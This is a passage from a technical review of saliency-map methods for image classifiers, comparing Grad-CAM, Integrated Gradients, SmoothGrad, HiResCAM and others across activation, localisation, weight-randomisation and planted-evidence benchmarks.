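$$\beta\sum_j|\gamma_j|\,\big|h_j-\tilde h_j\big|$$

The penalty weights each change in activation in proportion to the size of the loss gradient $\gamma_j$ at that unit, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's overall strength. A change in the grass feature would add almost nothing to the penalty, because its gradient is near zero. This weighting addresses the objection in the method, but the objection still applies to the published comparison, which uses the ordinary squared error and cosine without these weights.

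Weighting the measurements would help only to a limited extent. In ResNet50, the class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's averaged feature maps. If the measure summed the changes in those maps with the same weights, keeping their signs, it would equal the change in the class score, which the output tests already cover. A useful internal measure has to fall between counting every feature equally and counting only what reaches the output.

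In the first version, Zhang and McMillan tried to support the approach with an experiment that also reveals a weakness. They started from random noise and raised the class score by gradient descent while clipping gradients to match the activations of a real photograph. The photograph reappeared to a surprising extent, which they took as a sign that similar activations imply a similar input. If so, activation similarity largely measures how much of the original picture survives, including the background, and a mask can score well just by leaving the picture recognizable.

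The objection does not explain the gradient masks' poor result on the insertion test. If the masks had removed only the grass, the class probability would have stayed high, but it fell sharply. The objection does make the size of an activation gap a less reliable measure of the difference in faithfulness.

### Masks of equal smoothness

Separating texture from content requires masks that differ in only one of them. One could mask the image with the Grad-CAM map of an unrelated photograph. This map is as smooth as the image's own, and its only information about the image comes from photographers' tendency to put objects in the middle. A random shift would remove that information. One could also keep Grad-CAM's information but destroy its smoothness by choosing pixels at random within each region, in proportion to the region's score. The researcher would then count the boundaries at each masking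 level, confirm that the paired masks match, and record the activations at every depth.

If borrowed Grad-CAM maps keep the last layer's activations nearly as close to the original as the image's own maps do, the activation gap mostly reflects texture. If they do no better than gradient maps, the test measures whether a map highlights the right place. The early layers could easily produce the first result and the late layers the second. The estimate of 0.67 for an arbitrary smooth mask suggests that they would in VGG16.

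Zhang and McMillan's tables contain no masks of this kind. Song and colleagues tested random rectangles, which are close, but they measured the accuracy of retrained networks, not the activations of the original one. Muzellec and colleagues' random blobs scored about as badly as scattered pixels, but this doesn't show that smoothness has no effect, because their score subtracts deletion from insertion. A smoother mask raises both parts, so an uninformative ranking should score roughly zero whatever its texture. The activation comparison involves only insertion, so nothing cancels. Another way to test the idea would be to blur the gradient maps until they are as smooth as Grad-CAM's.

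## Whether the lead of class activation maps survives a same-layer comparison

Zhang and McMillan computed their gradient maps at the pixels and their class activation maps at a late layer, so the two kinds of map would still come from different depths of the network even if their masks were equally smooth. If gradient methods do as well as Grad-CAM when both use the same layer, Grad-CAM's lead comes from the layer and not from its formula.

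Late layers are useful for locating objects because their feature maps tend to respond to parts such as a beak or a wheel, while early filters respond to edges and colours anywhere in the image. Convolution and pooling also roughly preserve position, so a high activation in the top right of a feature map usually comes from the top right of the photograph. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) therefore consider it acceptable to enlarge a late map to the size of the image.

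Late feature maps do not produce a faithful saliency map without sensible weights. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* includes a control that gives each feature map a random weight between −1 and 1. On ResNet-50, keeping only the regions that these random maps highlighted lowered the network's confidence in its prediction by 67% on average, compared with 14% for Grad-CAM. Part of this difference may arise because the random maps highlighted only about half as much of the image.

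Grad-CAM's lead may reflect an easier task, since it covers only the classification head, while a gradient at the pixels has to cover the whole network. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) therefore argues that a fair comparison applies every method at the same layer.

### When the head is an average and one linear layer

For ResNet50, most of the comparison can be worked out algebraically. The class score is the average of the class activation map over positions, plus a bias, so its derivative with respect to $A_k(i,j)$ is $w_k^c/N$ at every position and for any activations. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero activations averages this derivative along its path, which leaves it unchanged, and multiplies it by $A_k(i,j)$. Summing these attributions over the feature maps at each position gives the following results.

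| Method, applied to the last layer | Score at position $(i,j)$ |
|---|---|
| Class activation map | $\sum_k w_k^cA_k(i,j)$ |
| Grad-CAM, before its ReLU | $\frac1N\sum_k w_k^cA_k(i,j)$ |
| Gradient times activation | $\frac1N\sum_k w_k^cA_k(i,j)$ |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | $\frac1N\sum_k w_k^cA_k(i,j)$ |
| Plain gradient or SmoothGrad | The same value at every position |

The first four differ only by a constant factor, so they rank the positions identically. In the earlier toy network with two feature maps, the second, third and fourth give 1 in the top left, −¼ in the top right and bottom left, and 0 in the bottom right. These values add up to ½, the class score.

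The map also describes the head exactly. Setting all activations at one position to zero lowers the class score by that position's value in the map, regardless of which other positions are already zero. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* treats each position as a player in a game and the class score as the payoff. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. Here a position contributes the same amount in every order, so its value in the map is its Shapley value.

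The last row of the table suggests that gradient methods do not all recover at the last layer. The plain gradient is the same at every position there because the head treats all positions alike, and averaging such flat gradients over noisy copies gives another flat map. Only the activations contain information about position. Integrated Gradients matches Grad-CAM because it multiplies by the activations, the same kind of factor that seemed to cause its problems at the pixels.

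The equality holds only at the layer that feeds directly into the average, which in ResNet50 is the output of the last stage after the skip connection. It applies to the class score but not to the probability, because the softmax is not linear. It also requires a baseline in which every feature map is zero, and a black image does not produce one. If the baseline is instead the activations for a black image, Integrated Gradients gives the photograph's class activation map minus the black image's, and the ranking changes wherever the black image's map is uneven.

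### Where VGG16 departs from this

VGG16's fully connected head has separate weights for each position, so the same feature can raise the class score at one position and lower it at another. Its two ReLU layers also make the gradient depend on the activations.

A head with one feature map and two positions shows how the methods separate. Let the activations be $a_1=2$ and $a_2=3$, and let the score be

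$$S=4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1-1)+a_2$$

which comes to 7. The gradient is 4 at the first position and 1 at the second.

| Method | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Gradient times activation | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Fall in score when the activation is set to zero | 4 | 3 | – |

Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to 2.5 and ranks the positions in the wrong order. Gradient times activation ranks them correctly but overstates the first position because it ignores the bias of −1 inside the ReLU. Without any biases, a ReLU head's score would grow in proportion to its activations. The gradient would then stay constant on the path from zero, so the last two methods would agree.

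In this example, Integrated Gradients exactly matches the effect of removing each activation, but it wouldn't if the positions interacted in the head. So the algebra doesn't establish which method is best at the last layer of VGG16, and answering that takes experiments.

### A grid of four photographs

Rao and colleagues first ran such experiments on VGG11 and ResNet18. The extended version of their paper, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), covers seven networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152, which are closely related to the two networks in Zhang and McMillan's comparison.

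Their first test is the grid pointing game, which Böhle and Schiele had introduced with Mario Fritz in 2021. It combines four photographs of different classes into one 2×2 image of 448×448 pixels. For the class of each photograph, an attribution method produces a map of the whole grid, and the localisation score is the share of the map's positive values that falls in the right cell:

$$L=\frac{\text{sum of positive scores in the right cell}}{\text{sum of positive scores in all four cells}}$$

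A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues used only photographs the network classified with at least 99% confidence, so that each cell contains strong evidence for its own class and probably little for the others. They scored 2,000 maps per method, applying each method at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input all localised poorly at the pixels, where a positive score was almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times activation localised about as well as Grad-CAM. When Rao and colleagues went through the layers one by one, Integrated Gradients improved steadily from the pixels to the last layer in all seven networks.

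Grad-CAM did poorly at every depth except near the end of the network. At VGG19's input pixels, most class activation methods had a lower median score than a uniform map. This is unsurprising given Grad-CAM's formula. When the feature maps are the red, green and blue channels, Grad-CAM computes one weight per colour and adds the weighted channels together. The result is little more than a copy of the photograph and has almost nothing to do with the class.

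Class activation maps therefore don't have a general lead over gradient maps at equal depth. They need a late layer, where Integrated Gradients does about as well, and Integrated Gradients can also be used at other layers. The plain gradient doesn't improve at the last layer as Integrated Gradients does. On the networks with global average pooling, its localisation score there is a constant, as the derivation predicts. On VGG19, its last-layer maps are noisy and only slightly concentrated in the right cell.

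For VGG19, the test also changes the network a little. The head is sized for a single photograph, so it has to slide over the larger feature maps, and the network then averages its outputs. This averaging makes the head treat positions more alike than in an ordinary VGG19. The methods might agree less without it.

### Disconnecting the photographs

A low score on the grid test can mean either that the map is unfaithful or that the model responds to evidence outside the target cell. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, fur in one cell may raise the model's score for the breed in the other, and a faithful map would then highlight both cells.

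To rule this out, Rao and colleagues built a second test, DiFull, in which the cells are fully disconnected. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head. The other three cells cannot affect that head's score, so any attribution a map gives them is wrong. Masking cannot guarantee this, because the network still processes the replacement pixels and can respond to the shape they form.

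The test also places two photographs of the same class, such as butterflies, in opposite corners. A method that highlights any butterfly will mark both, even though only one is connected to the class score being explained.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input scored almost perfectly at every depth. This is weak evidence that they are faithful, because the derivative of a score with respect to anything disconnected from it is zero by the chain rule. A faithful method must pass the test, but so would a gradient map that was pure noise within the right cell. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't judge whether the scores inside that cell are correct.

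A milder version, DiPart, separates the heads but lets the convolutions run across the borders between cells, as in an ordinary network. The results were very similar, though gradient methods localised slightly worse closer to the input, where receptive fields overlap the neighbouring cells.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods that pass the class score backwards through the network and divide it among the units of each layer. The version that Rao and colleagues mainly used localised well on the grid at every depth, including the pixels, so a long backward pass doesn't have to ruin localisation. But the two tests together suggest that its good grid scores depend on leaving out part of the computation. In most convolutional layers, it passes the score back only through positive contributions. When Rao and colleagues gave negative contributions nearly equal weight,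 LRP localised poorly at the pixels. They also constructed a network that computes exactly the same function as the original but for which LRP assigned nearly everything to the disconnected cells.

### Grad-CAM's averaged weights

Grad-CAM failed the disconnected test at the last layer, where it usually does best, and gave high scores to both photographs of the repeated class. This happened because Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions.

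Suppose a 2×2 feature map responds to butterflies and has an activation of 4 in the top left cell and 4 in the bottom right. The head for the top left cell uses only the activation there, so its gradient is 1 in that cell and 0 in the other three. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to ¼, multiplies the whole feature map by ¼, and gives both butterflies a score of 1, even though the bottom right one has no effect on the head's output. Multiplying the gradient by the activation at each position gives the top left butterfly 4 and the bottom right one 0. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same kind of fault in Grad-CAM on a network whose output could not depend on part of its input.

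Draelos and Carin had proposed this position-by-position product in 2020 under the name HiResCAM:

$$H_c(i,j)=\sum_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}\,A_k(i,j)$$

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single averaged weight, so it can only rescale the whole map or flip all its signs together. It can't represent a feature that counts as evidence for the class on the left and against it on the right. When the head is a single fully connected layer with separate weights for each position, the class score is the sum of $w_k^c(i,j)A_k(i,j)$ over all feature maps and positions, plus a bias. HiResCAM's value at each position is exactly the sum of that position's terms over all feature maps.

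So repairing a class activation map means turning it into an ordinary gradient-times-activation map. The same formula applied at the pixels is gradient times input, one of the noisy methods, so it is hard to argue that the two families differ in principle.

To see how often the averaging matters, Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. They measured the distance between each method's maps and the positions' true contributions to the class score. Grad-CAM's distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 depending on the class and network, so its maps departed from the true contributions for every class. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero, because its formula defines the contributions in these networks.

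Grad-CAM's maps nevertheless overlapped the objects slightly better. The average overlap (the area shared by the map and the object, divided by the total area they cover) was 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet. In 3,750 judgments, paid online workers also rated Grad-CAM's highlights as larger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with an object must not be used to test faithfulness, since a network may rely on the background.

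They also show CT scans in which a network detected lung abnormalities. Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor relying on the Grad-CAM map could mistakenly conclude that the network had used the wrong organ.

HiResCAM's guarantee covers only positions in the last layer, each of which depends on a large part of the photograph. It also requires a head with only one fully connected layer, so it doesn't extend to VGG16. In such networks there is an argument for averaging the gradients, since *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* notes that they may be noisy or close to zero, whereas activations preserve the image's layout more reliably. On VGG16, keeping only the regions that HiResCAM highlighted reduced the network's confidence by 25.1%, compared with 22.4% for Grad-CAM++. But HiResCAM highlighted less of the image, so this difference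 doesn't show that Grad-CAM++ is more faithful.

The averaging fault doesn't affect Grad-CAM at the last layer of an ordinary ResNet50, because all positions there have the same gradient and the average loses nothing. Grad-CAM fails the disconnected test on ResNet152 only because the test gives each cell its own head, which makes the gradients differ between cells. If Zhang and McMillan used the usual layer in their comparison, the fault could have affected Grad-CAM on VGG16 but not on ResNet50.

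### Blurring Integrated Gradients

Blurring an attribution map can improve localisation, as can choosing a later layer. Rao and colleagues also computed Integrated Gradients at the pixels and blurred the resulting map with a Gaussian kernel. On VGG19, wider kernels gave higher scores on the grid test. At a width of 257 pixels, the score exceeded that of last-layer Grad-CAM, even though the blurred map was still computed through the whole network.

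The reason is probably that positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose the right cell has four pixels with scores of 5, −4, 3 and −2, and a wrong cell has 4, −5, 3 and −4. The localisation score ignores negative values, so it is 8 / (8 + 7), or 0.53. If we first add up the scores within each cell, we get 2 and −2, and the localisation score rises to 1. Blurring does a softer version of this addition, which brings out information about the right cell that the original map held only in its local sums.

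The grid test involves no masking, so artificial edges from masks can't explain why smoother maps do better in it. Blurring seems to recover real information about where the evidence for a class is.

However, the test requires little precision. The kernel's standard deviation is a quarter of its width, or 64 pixels for the widest one, and each cell is 224 pixels across. A map blurred that heavily can still distinguish the quarters of the image but may not separate a bird from the branch it sits on. Blurring also pushes scores over the borders between cells, which is why blurred maps lose some of their near-perfect results in the disconnected test. By a rough calculation, if a map spread its scores evenly over the correct cell, the widest kernel would lower its localisation score from 1 to about 0.8.

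The next table gives the rank correlation across images between the localisation scores of blurred pixel-level maps and those of last-layer Grad-CAM.

| Method and network | No blur | 17 pixels | 65 pixels | 129 pixels | 257 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
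| Gradient times input, ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

A high correlation means the two methods succeed and fail on the same images. They may still highlight different pixels, although the example maps for VGG19 look alike.

Gradient times input hardly benefits on ResNet152, which Rao and colleagues attribute to batch normalization. For a given image, a ReLU network's class score is

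$$S_c(x)=\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}+B(x)$$

where $B(x)$ collects all the biases that reach the output along open paths. Gradient times input distributes only the first term. Batch normalization centres the values that enter the next layer around zero, so a feature that is present but weaker than average gets a negative value, and its contribution changes sign. A bias makes up the difference. Much of the evidence can then end up in $B(x)$, and blurring can't recover what the map never contained. Integrated Gradients avoids this because its scores add up to the change in class score whatever the biases are.

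Rao and colleagues checked this by blurring maps for a VGG19 with batch normalization, and gradient times input again showed no systematic improvement. This is fairly good evidence, although the two versions of VGG19 also have different trained weights.

They also compared blurring with SmoothGrad's noisy copies, which they applied to Integrated Gradients and to gradient times input on VGG11 and ResNet18. Blurring localised better in every case except gradient times input on ResNet18. Blurring also needs no extra passes through the network. They used only 15 noisy copies per image, but chose the best noise level for each case.

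### How much the choice of layer matters

Recent work confirms that a method's scores depend heavily on the layer, and that no single layer is best for everything. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) compared methods on 566 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, after using another 50 to choose layers for several of the methods. The pointing game measures how often the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Pixel flipping removes pixels from the highest-ranked down and measures how far the class score falls over the first 20%. Higher scores are better on both.

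| Network | Method and layer | Pointing game | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Integrated Gradients, pixels | 0.797 | 1.851 |
| | Grad-CAM++, last layer | 0.827 | 1.245 |
| | LayerCAM, layer 14 | 0.798 | 2.474 |
| | LayerCAM, layer 2 | 0.855 | 2.191 |
| | Random map | 0.458 | 1.585 |
| ResNet18 | Integrated Gradients, first layer | 0.777 | 1.226 |
| | Grad-CAM, last stage | 0.945 | 0.829 |
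| | LayerCAM, second stage | 0.865 | 1.428 |
| | LayerCAM, last stage | 0.971 | 0.890 |
| | Random map | 0.440 | 1.067 |

LayerCAM, in their version, is HiResCAM followed by a ReLU, so its results show the effect of changing only the layer. On ResNet18, moving it from the second stage to the last improves the pointing game score from 0.865 to 0.971 but cuts the pixel-flipping score by more than a third. Whether it scores better or worse than Integrated Gradients on pixel flipping depends on the layer.

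On both networks, Integrated Gradients beats the late class activation maps on pixel flipping but loses to them in the pointing game. A random map also beats Grad-CAM++ on VGG16 and Grad-CAM on ResNet18 on pixel flipping, so a better score on this test doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful map. Removing scattered pixels damages an image more than removing one region, which improves the score. But Integrated Gradients also beats the random map, and both produce scattered masks, so its ranking of pixels contains some correct information.

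Zimmermann and Loho did not apply Integrated Gradients at later layers, so their results are not a full same-layer comparison. They still show that quoting a single score for a method without naming the layer is risky.

### Localisation is not activation preservation

None of these experiments measured how masking an image changes a network's activations. The grid tests record where a map's positive scores fall, whereas Zhang and McMillan recorded how far masked images move the activations. A map could get a perfect localisation score by marking a single pixel in the right cell and leaving every other pixel at zero. The ranking of the remaining pixels would then be arbitrary, and a mask based on it could disturb the activations as badly as a random one.

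For ResNet50, the derivation still shows, without an experiment, that Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline at the last layer ranks positions as Grad-CAM does, except for the negative ones, which Grad-CAM's ReLU turns into ties. After the same enlargement, the two maps produce practically the same masks, so the masked images have practically the same activations at every depth. The whole gap between the two methods at the last stage (a cosine similarity of 0.510 against 0.822 on the bird photographs) must therefore come from computing Integrated Gradients at the pixels rather than from its formula alone.

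Moving to the last layer removes the backward pass through the convolutions, replaces 50,176 values with 49, and changes the baseline from an image to feature maps set to zero. Any of these changes could account for the difference, so the result doesn't identify what goes wrong at the pixels. The move also doesn't help the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, because their last-layer maps are flat and can't rank locations for masking.

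VGG16 has no such shortcut. The results on VGG19 make it plausible that Integrated Gradients at block 5, or a blurred pixel-level map, would keep the activations about as close to the original as Grad-CAM does, but nobody appears to have measured this. The closest evidence comes from Muzellec and colleagues, who filtered pixel-level maps. How much the filtering helped Integrated Gradients on ResNet50 depended on what replaced the masked pixels.

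## Whether tests with a known answer give the same ranking

Most of the evidence for class activation maps comes from masked images, which have their own problems. Experimenters can avoid masking by using tests where the right answer is known in advance. One way is to destroy what the network has learned and check whether the map changes. Another is to plant the evidence for a class in known pixels and check whether the map highlights them. In these tests, class activation maps still outperform other methods when the planted evidence is a large object, but they mostly lose this advantage when it consists of small shapes or single pixels.

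### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compute a map for a trained network, replace the learned weights with random ones, and compute the map again for the same image. In the cascading version, they randomise the layers cumulatively, starting at the class scores and working back towards the pixels. In another version, they randomise one layer at a time and keep the learned weights in the others. A map that hardly changes can't help find faults in what the network has learned.

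They measure the similarity of the two maps in four ways: the rank correlation of the absolute scores, the rank correlation of the signed scores, the structural similarity index (which compares local patterns of light and dark), and the correlation between summaries of the edges in each map.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass because their maps change when the network's weights are randomized. Guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM fail. Whether Integrated Gradients passes depends on how the maps are compared. On Inception v3, an ImageNet network, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had random weights. The rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high, but that of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

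This split follows from the factor $x_i-x'_i$, which copies the image into the map. Suppose an image has a black background, a share $p$ of its pixels is equally bright, and the baseline is black. The background scores zero whatever the network is. If the two networks' gradients are unrelated and have random signs, the expected rank correlation of the absolute scores is

$$\rho=\frac{3(1-p)}{3(1-p)+p^2}$$

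When a fifth of the pixels are bright, the absolute correlation is 0.98 even though the gradients are unrelated. The signed correlation is zero because the tied background pixels rank between the negative and positive scores. A high absolute correlation therefore shows that the image dominates the map, but not that the gradients do not depend on the weights.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Maps from plain gradients and SmoothGrad differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the structure of the input.

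### What a pass is worth

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM both pass the test, so it can't show which is more faithful. A method that returned fresh random noise for every network would also pass, with a rank correlation of about zero. Noise therefore improves a map's result on this test, although it worsens the result on the insertion test.

Smooth maps have the opposite problem. Measured by structural similarity, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two guided methods that failed. Some similarity is expected early in the cascade, when only the layers above the feature maps have been randomized. The feature maps are still intact, so a position where many of them are active tends to get a large positive or negative value whatever the weights are. Binder and colleagues criticised the test in 2023 partly for this reason.

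*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified reacts to randomisation. The rank correlation dropped to nearly zero once the last layer was randomised and stayed there. The paper suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, a gradient map changes partly because of added noise, and not only because the network has lost what it had learned.

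Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task distorts the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even a random network's output depends on it. A good method could therefore highlight the digit for both the trained and the random network. The same may happen with ImageNet photographs that show one centred object.

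In their causal analysis, the task affects the map in two ways: it determines what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses for the test. To separate the two, they hold the image fixed and average over tasks $t$ that could have produced it:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(M(x;f_t)-M(x;f_0)\big)\Pr(t\mid x)$$

Here $M(x;f_t)$ is the map for a network trained on task $t$, and $M(x;f_0)$ is the map for a random network. The original test is the case with only natural tasks.

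They then built tasks in which a trained network should rely on a different part of the image. In one, the network was trained to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, they put two small photographs side by side in random order, and only one determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for this network and both photographs for a random network.

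This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it doesn't show that the method is faithful. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle that a map should depend on the network, and conclude that the test may be too weak to separate most methods. Someone debugging an ImageNet network can also reply that a map that stays the same on ImageNet images is of little use to them, however it behaves on other tasks.

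Yona and Greenfeld's result for plain gradients also seems to conflict with the feature leakage in Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST, where gradients highlighted the empty block as well. Both experiments placed the evidence at random, but Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a pretrained network and judged the maps from examples, so it's hard to say which difference matters.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps from its own transformer and uses absolute rank correlation as one of two measures.

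### Large objects in photographs

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each object was a third to a half the size of the scene. Every object class appeared in every scene class, so the objects gave no clue to the scene.

One ImageNet-trained ResNet50 was fine-tuned to name the object in each image, and another to name the scene. When the objects were removed, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. The object pixels therefore matter a great deal to the first network's accuracy and very little to the second's.

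Their benchmark, BAM, has three measures:

- **Model contrast** is the average score of the object's pixels for the object network minus their average score for the scene network.
- **Input dependence** is the share of images in which the scene network's map gives the object a lower score than the scenery it covers.
- **Input independence** uses a dog-like patch, optimised so that adding it barely changes any class score. The measure is the share of images in which the patch changes the score of its region by no more than 10%.

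Grad-CAM had the best model contrast of the saliency maps, followed by SmoothGrad. This agrees with the activation ranking. On the other two measures, Grad-CAM and plain gradients did best. Most of the other methods gave the useless patch a much higher score in over 80% of images.

Yang and Kim attribute this partly to multiplying by the input, as Integrated Gradients does, but that can't explain SmoothGrad, which doesn't multiply by the input. The optimisation makes the patch harmless only in the original image. The patch may well affect the class scores once noise is added, as in SmoothGrad, or the image is darkened, as in Integrated Gradients. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM evaluate the network only at the original image, so this measure suits them.

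In a finer version of the test, the researchers trained scene networks on images in which a dog appeared in one to ten of the ten scene classes. The more classes contain the dog, the less useful it is for identifying the scene. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed the loss of accuracy when the dog was removed, while the other saliency maps changed much less. This is good evidence for Grad-CAM because the test covers degrees of importance and uses one of the architectures in the activation comparison.

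### Small artefacts in bird photographs

A network may not use planted evidence if it can get the answer elsewhere. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) prevented this by labelling bird photographs with a coin flip. They then added an artefact to every image with a positive label: a watermark, a stripe of noise, a stripe of shifted colour, a dimmed centre or a blurred edge. Because the birds no longer carried information about the label, a network could beat chance on new images only by using the artefact.

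They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from scratch, and 70% of them passed 95% test accuracy. For these networks, they measured the share of a map's total score that fell in the region $F$ where the artefact could appear:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i|s_i|}$$

The region is the same for both labels, because the absence of a watermark is also evidence. A correct map should score close to 1, while a uniform map scores the fraction of the image that the region covers.

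None of the five methods came consistently close to 1. SHAP did best, ahead of plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, and put 69% of its total in regions covering 40% of the image, on average. This version, GradientSHAP, is a close relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case the test images. The researchers did not test Integrated Gradients itself, but the result adds to the doubts about its last place in the activation data.

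The size of the artefacts may have put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. In ResNet-34, each position in the last layer corresponds to 32×32 pixels of the image. If one column of positions has the same high value and the rest are zero, linear upsampling spreads the column over 64 pixels. A 20-pixel-wide stripe down the middle then contains only 53% of the map's total value, even though Grad-CAM highlighted the right positions.

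Networks must have relied more on the artefact as their accuracy rose during training, but only SHAP on watermarks consistently showed this increase. The methods also often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, which could mislead someone trying to understand a negative prediction.

### Shapes and single pixels

A trained network may not use all of the planted evidence, even if its accuracy is perfect. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with two training images, each containing one object in the centre and one at the edge. The trained network classified both images correctly from the edge objects alone and was at chance with only the central ones. A map that left out the central objects would therefore have been right, but would have been scored as wrong against the planted evidence.

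They therefore set the weights by hand. For a whole number $x$, the expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the result for $i=N$ from the result for $i=N-1$ gives a unit that outputs 1 only when $x=N$. Three such units, one per colour channel, can detect an exact colour, and further layers count the pixels.

One network counts white pixels and returns the remainder after division by a fixed number. Others find the most common colour in an image. Each relevant pixel contributes equally to the count, so the correct attribution is known exactly.

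The images contain four patches, but about half the pixels inside each patch have the background colour. This puts smooth maps at a disadvantage. A map that marks every pixel of every patch equally has perfect recall, because it covers all the relevant pixels, but its precision is only 0.5. The F1 score, which combines the two, is then 0.67.

Integrated Gradients ranked above Grad-CAM in all three comparisons. For the white-pixel network, it came third by F1 and Grad-CAM seventh among eleven entries, which included a random and a constant map. In the two comparisons on colour networks, with eight methods each, it was only one place ahead, ranking seventh and fourth to Grad-CAM's eighth and fifth. Zhang and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's low precision to the blur from enlarging its maps. Grad-CAM did pass their threshold when they smoothed the right answer and counted only the positive evidence.

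Integrated Gradients passed the threshold when the baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), but failed when it was black, which looks nearly identical. These networks respond to exact colours, so the choice of baseline probably matters more here than in a trained network.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the insertion test against the known answer. For the white-pixel network, the insertion ranking and the known-answer ranking had a correlation of 0.94. For a colour network built to respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, they report a correlation of 0.02. Recomputing it from the ranks they list gives −0.36, so the exact figure is doubtful, but with either value insertion was useless as a guide for this network. Insertion ranked Integrated Gradients first, but it came seventh when methods were ranked by the known answer.

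In *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) trained the same small convolutional network on three collections of images showing simple shapes on textured backgrounds. The backgrounds were binary lines in the first collection, a single wood texture in the second, and one of 5,640 textures in the third. The network's predictions were nearly perfect on each collection.

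Two measures compare each map with the known importance of the shapes. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to rearrange a map's scores to match the known importance, so lower is better. The overlap adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel, so higher is better. Each cell gives the distance, then the overlap.

| Method | Lines | Wood | Many textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.074 / 0.061 | 0.056 / 0.047 | 0.030 / 0.119 |
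| Integrated Gradients | 0.064 / 0.077 | 0.045 / 0.073 | 0.030 / 0.144 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.270 / 0.027 | 0.322 / 0.020 | 0.249 / 0.025 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.225 / 0.084 | 0.313 / 0.029 | 0.256 / 0.038 |

The ranking by distance is almost the reverse of the activation ranking. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients do far better than Grad-CAM on all three collections. Grad-CAM leads only in overlap on the line backgrounds, where bright lines made the gradient maps noisy.

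Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's result to misalignment from enlarging its maps, but they did not test this. A slight blur should increase the distance only slightly, since it moves the scores only a short way. Grad-CAM's maps were therefore probably very broad or in the wrong place.

They suggest that SmoothGrad failed because its noisy copies don't look like the training images. They used default settings for every method, so a lower noise level might have helped. The overlap scores are also hard to interpret without a uniform map for comparison. If the right answer is spread evenly over shapes that cover 3% of the image, a uniform map has an overlap of 0.03.

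### The rankings side by side

The table ranks only the four methods, with 1 as the best. A range means that the order within it varies or that the study doesn't state the order.

| Test | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer activations (Zhang and McMillan) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Random weights (Adebayo and colleagues) | passes | mixed | – | passes |
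| Pasted objects, model contrast (Yang and Kim) | 3–4 | 3–4 | 2 | 1 |
| Pasted objects, other two measures (Yang and Kim) | 1–2 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 1–2 |
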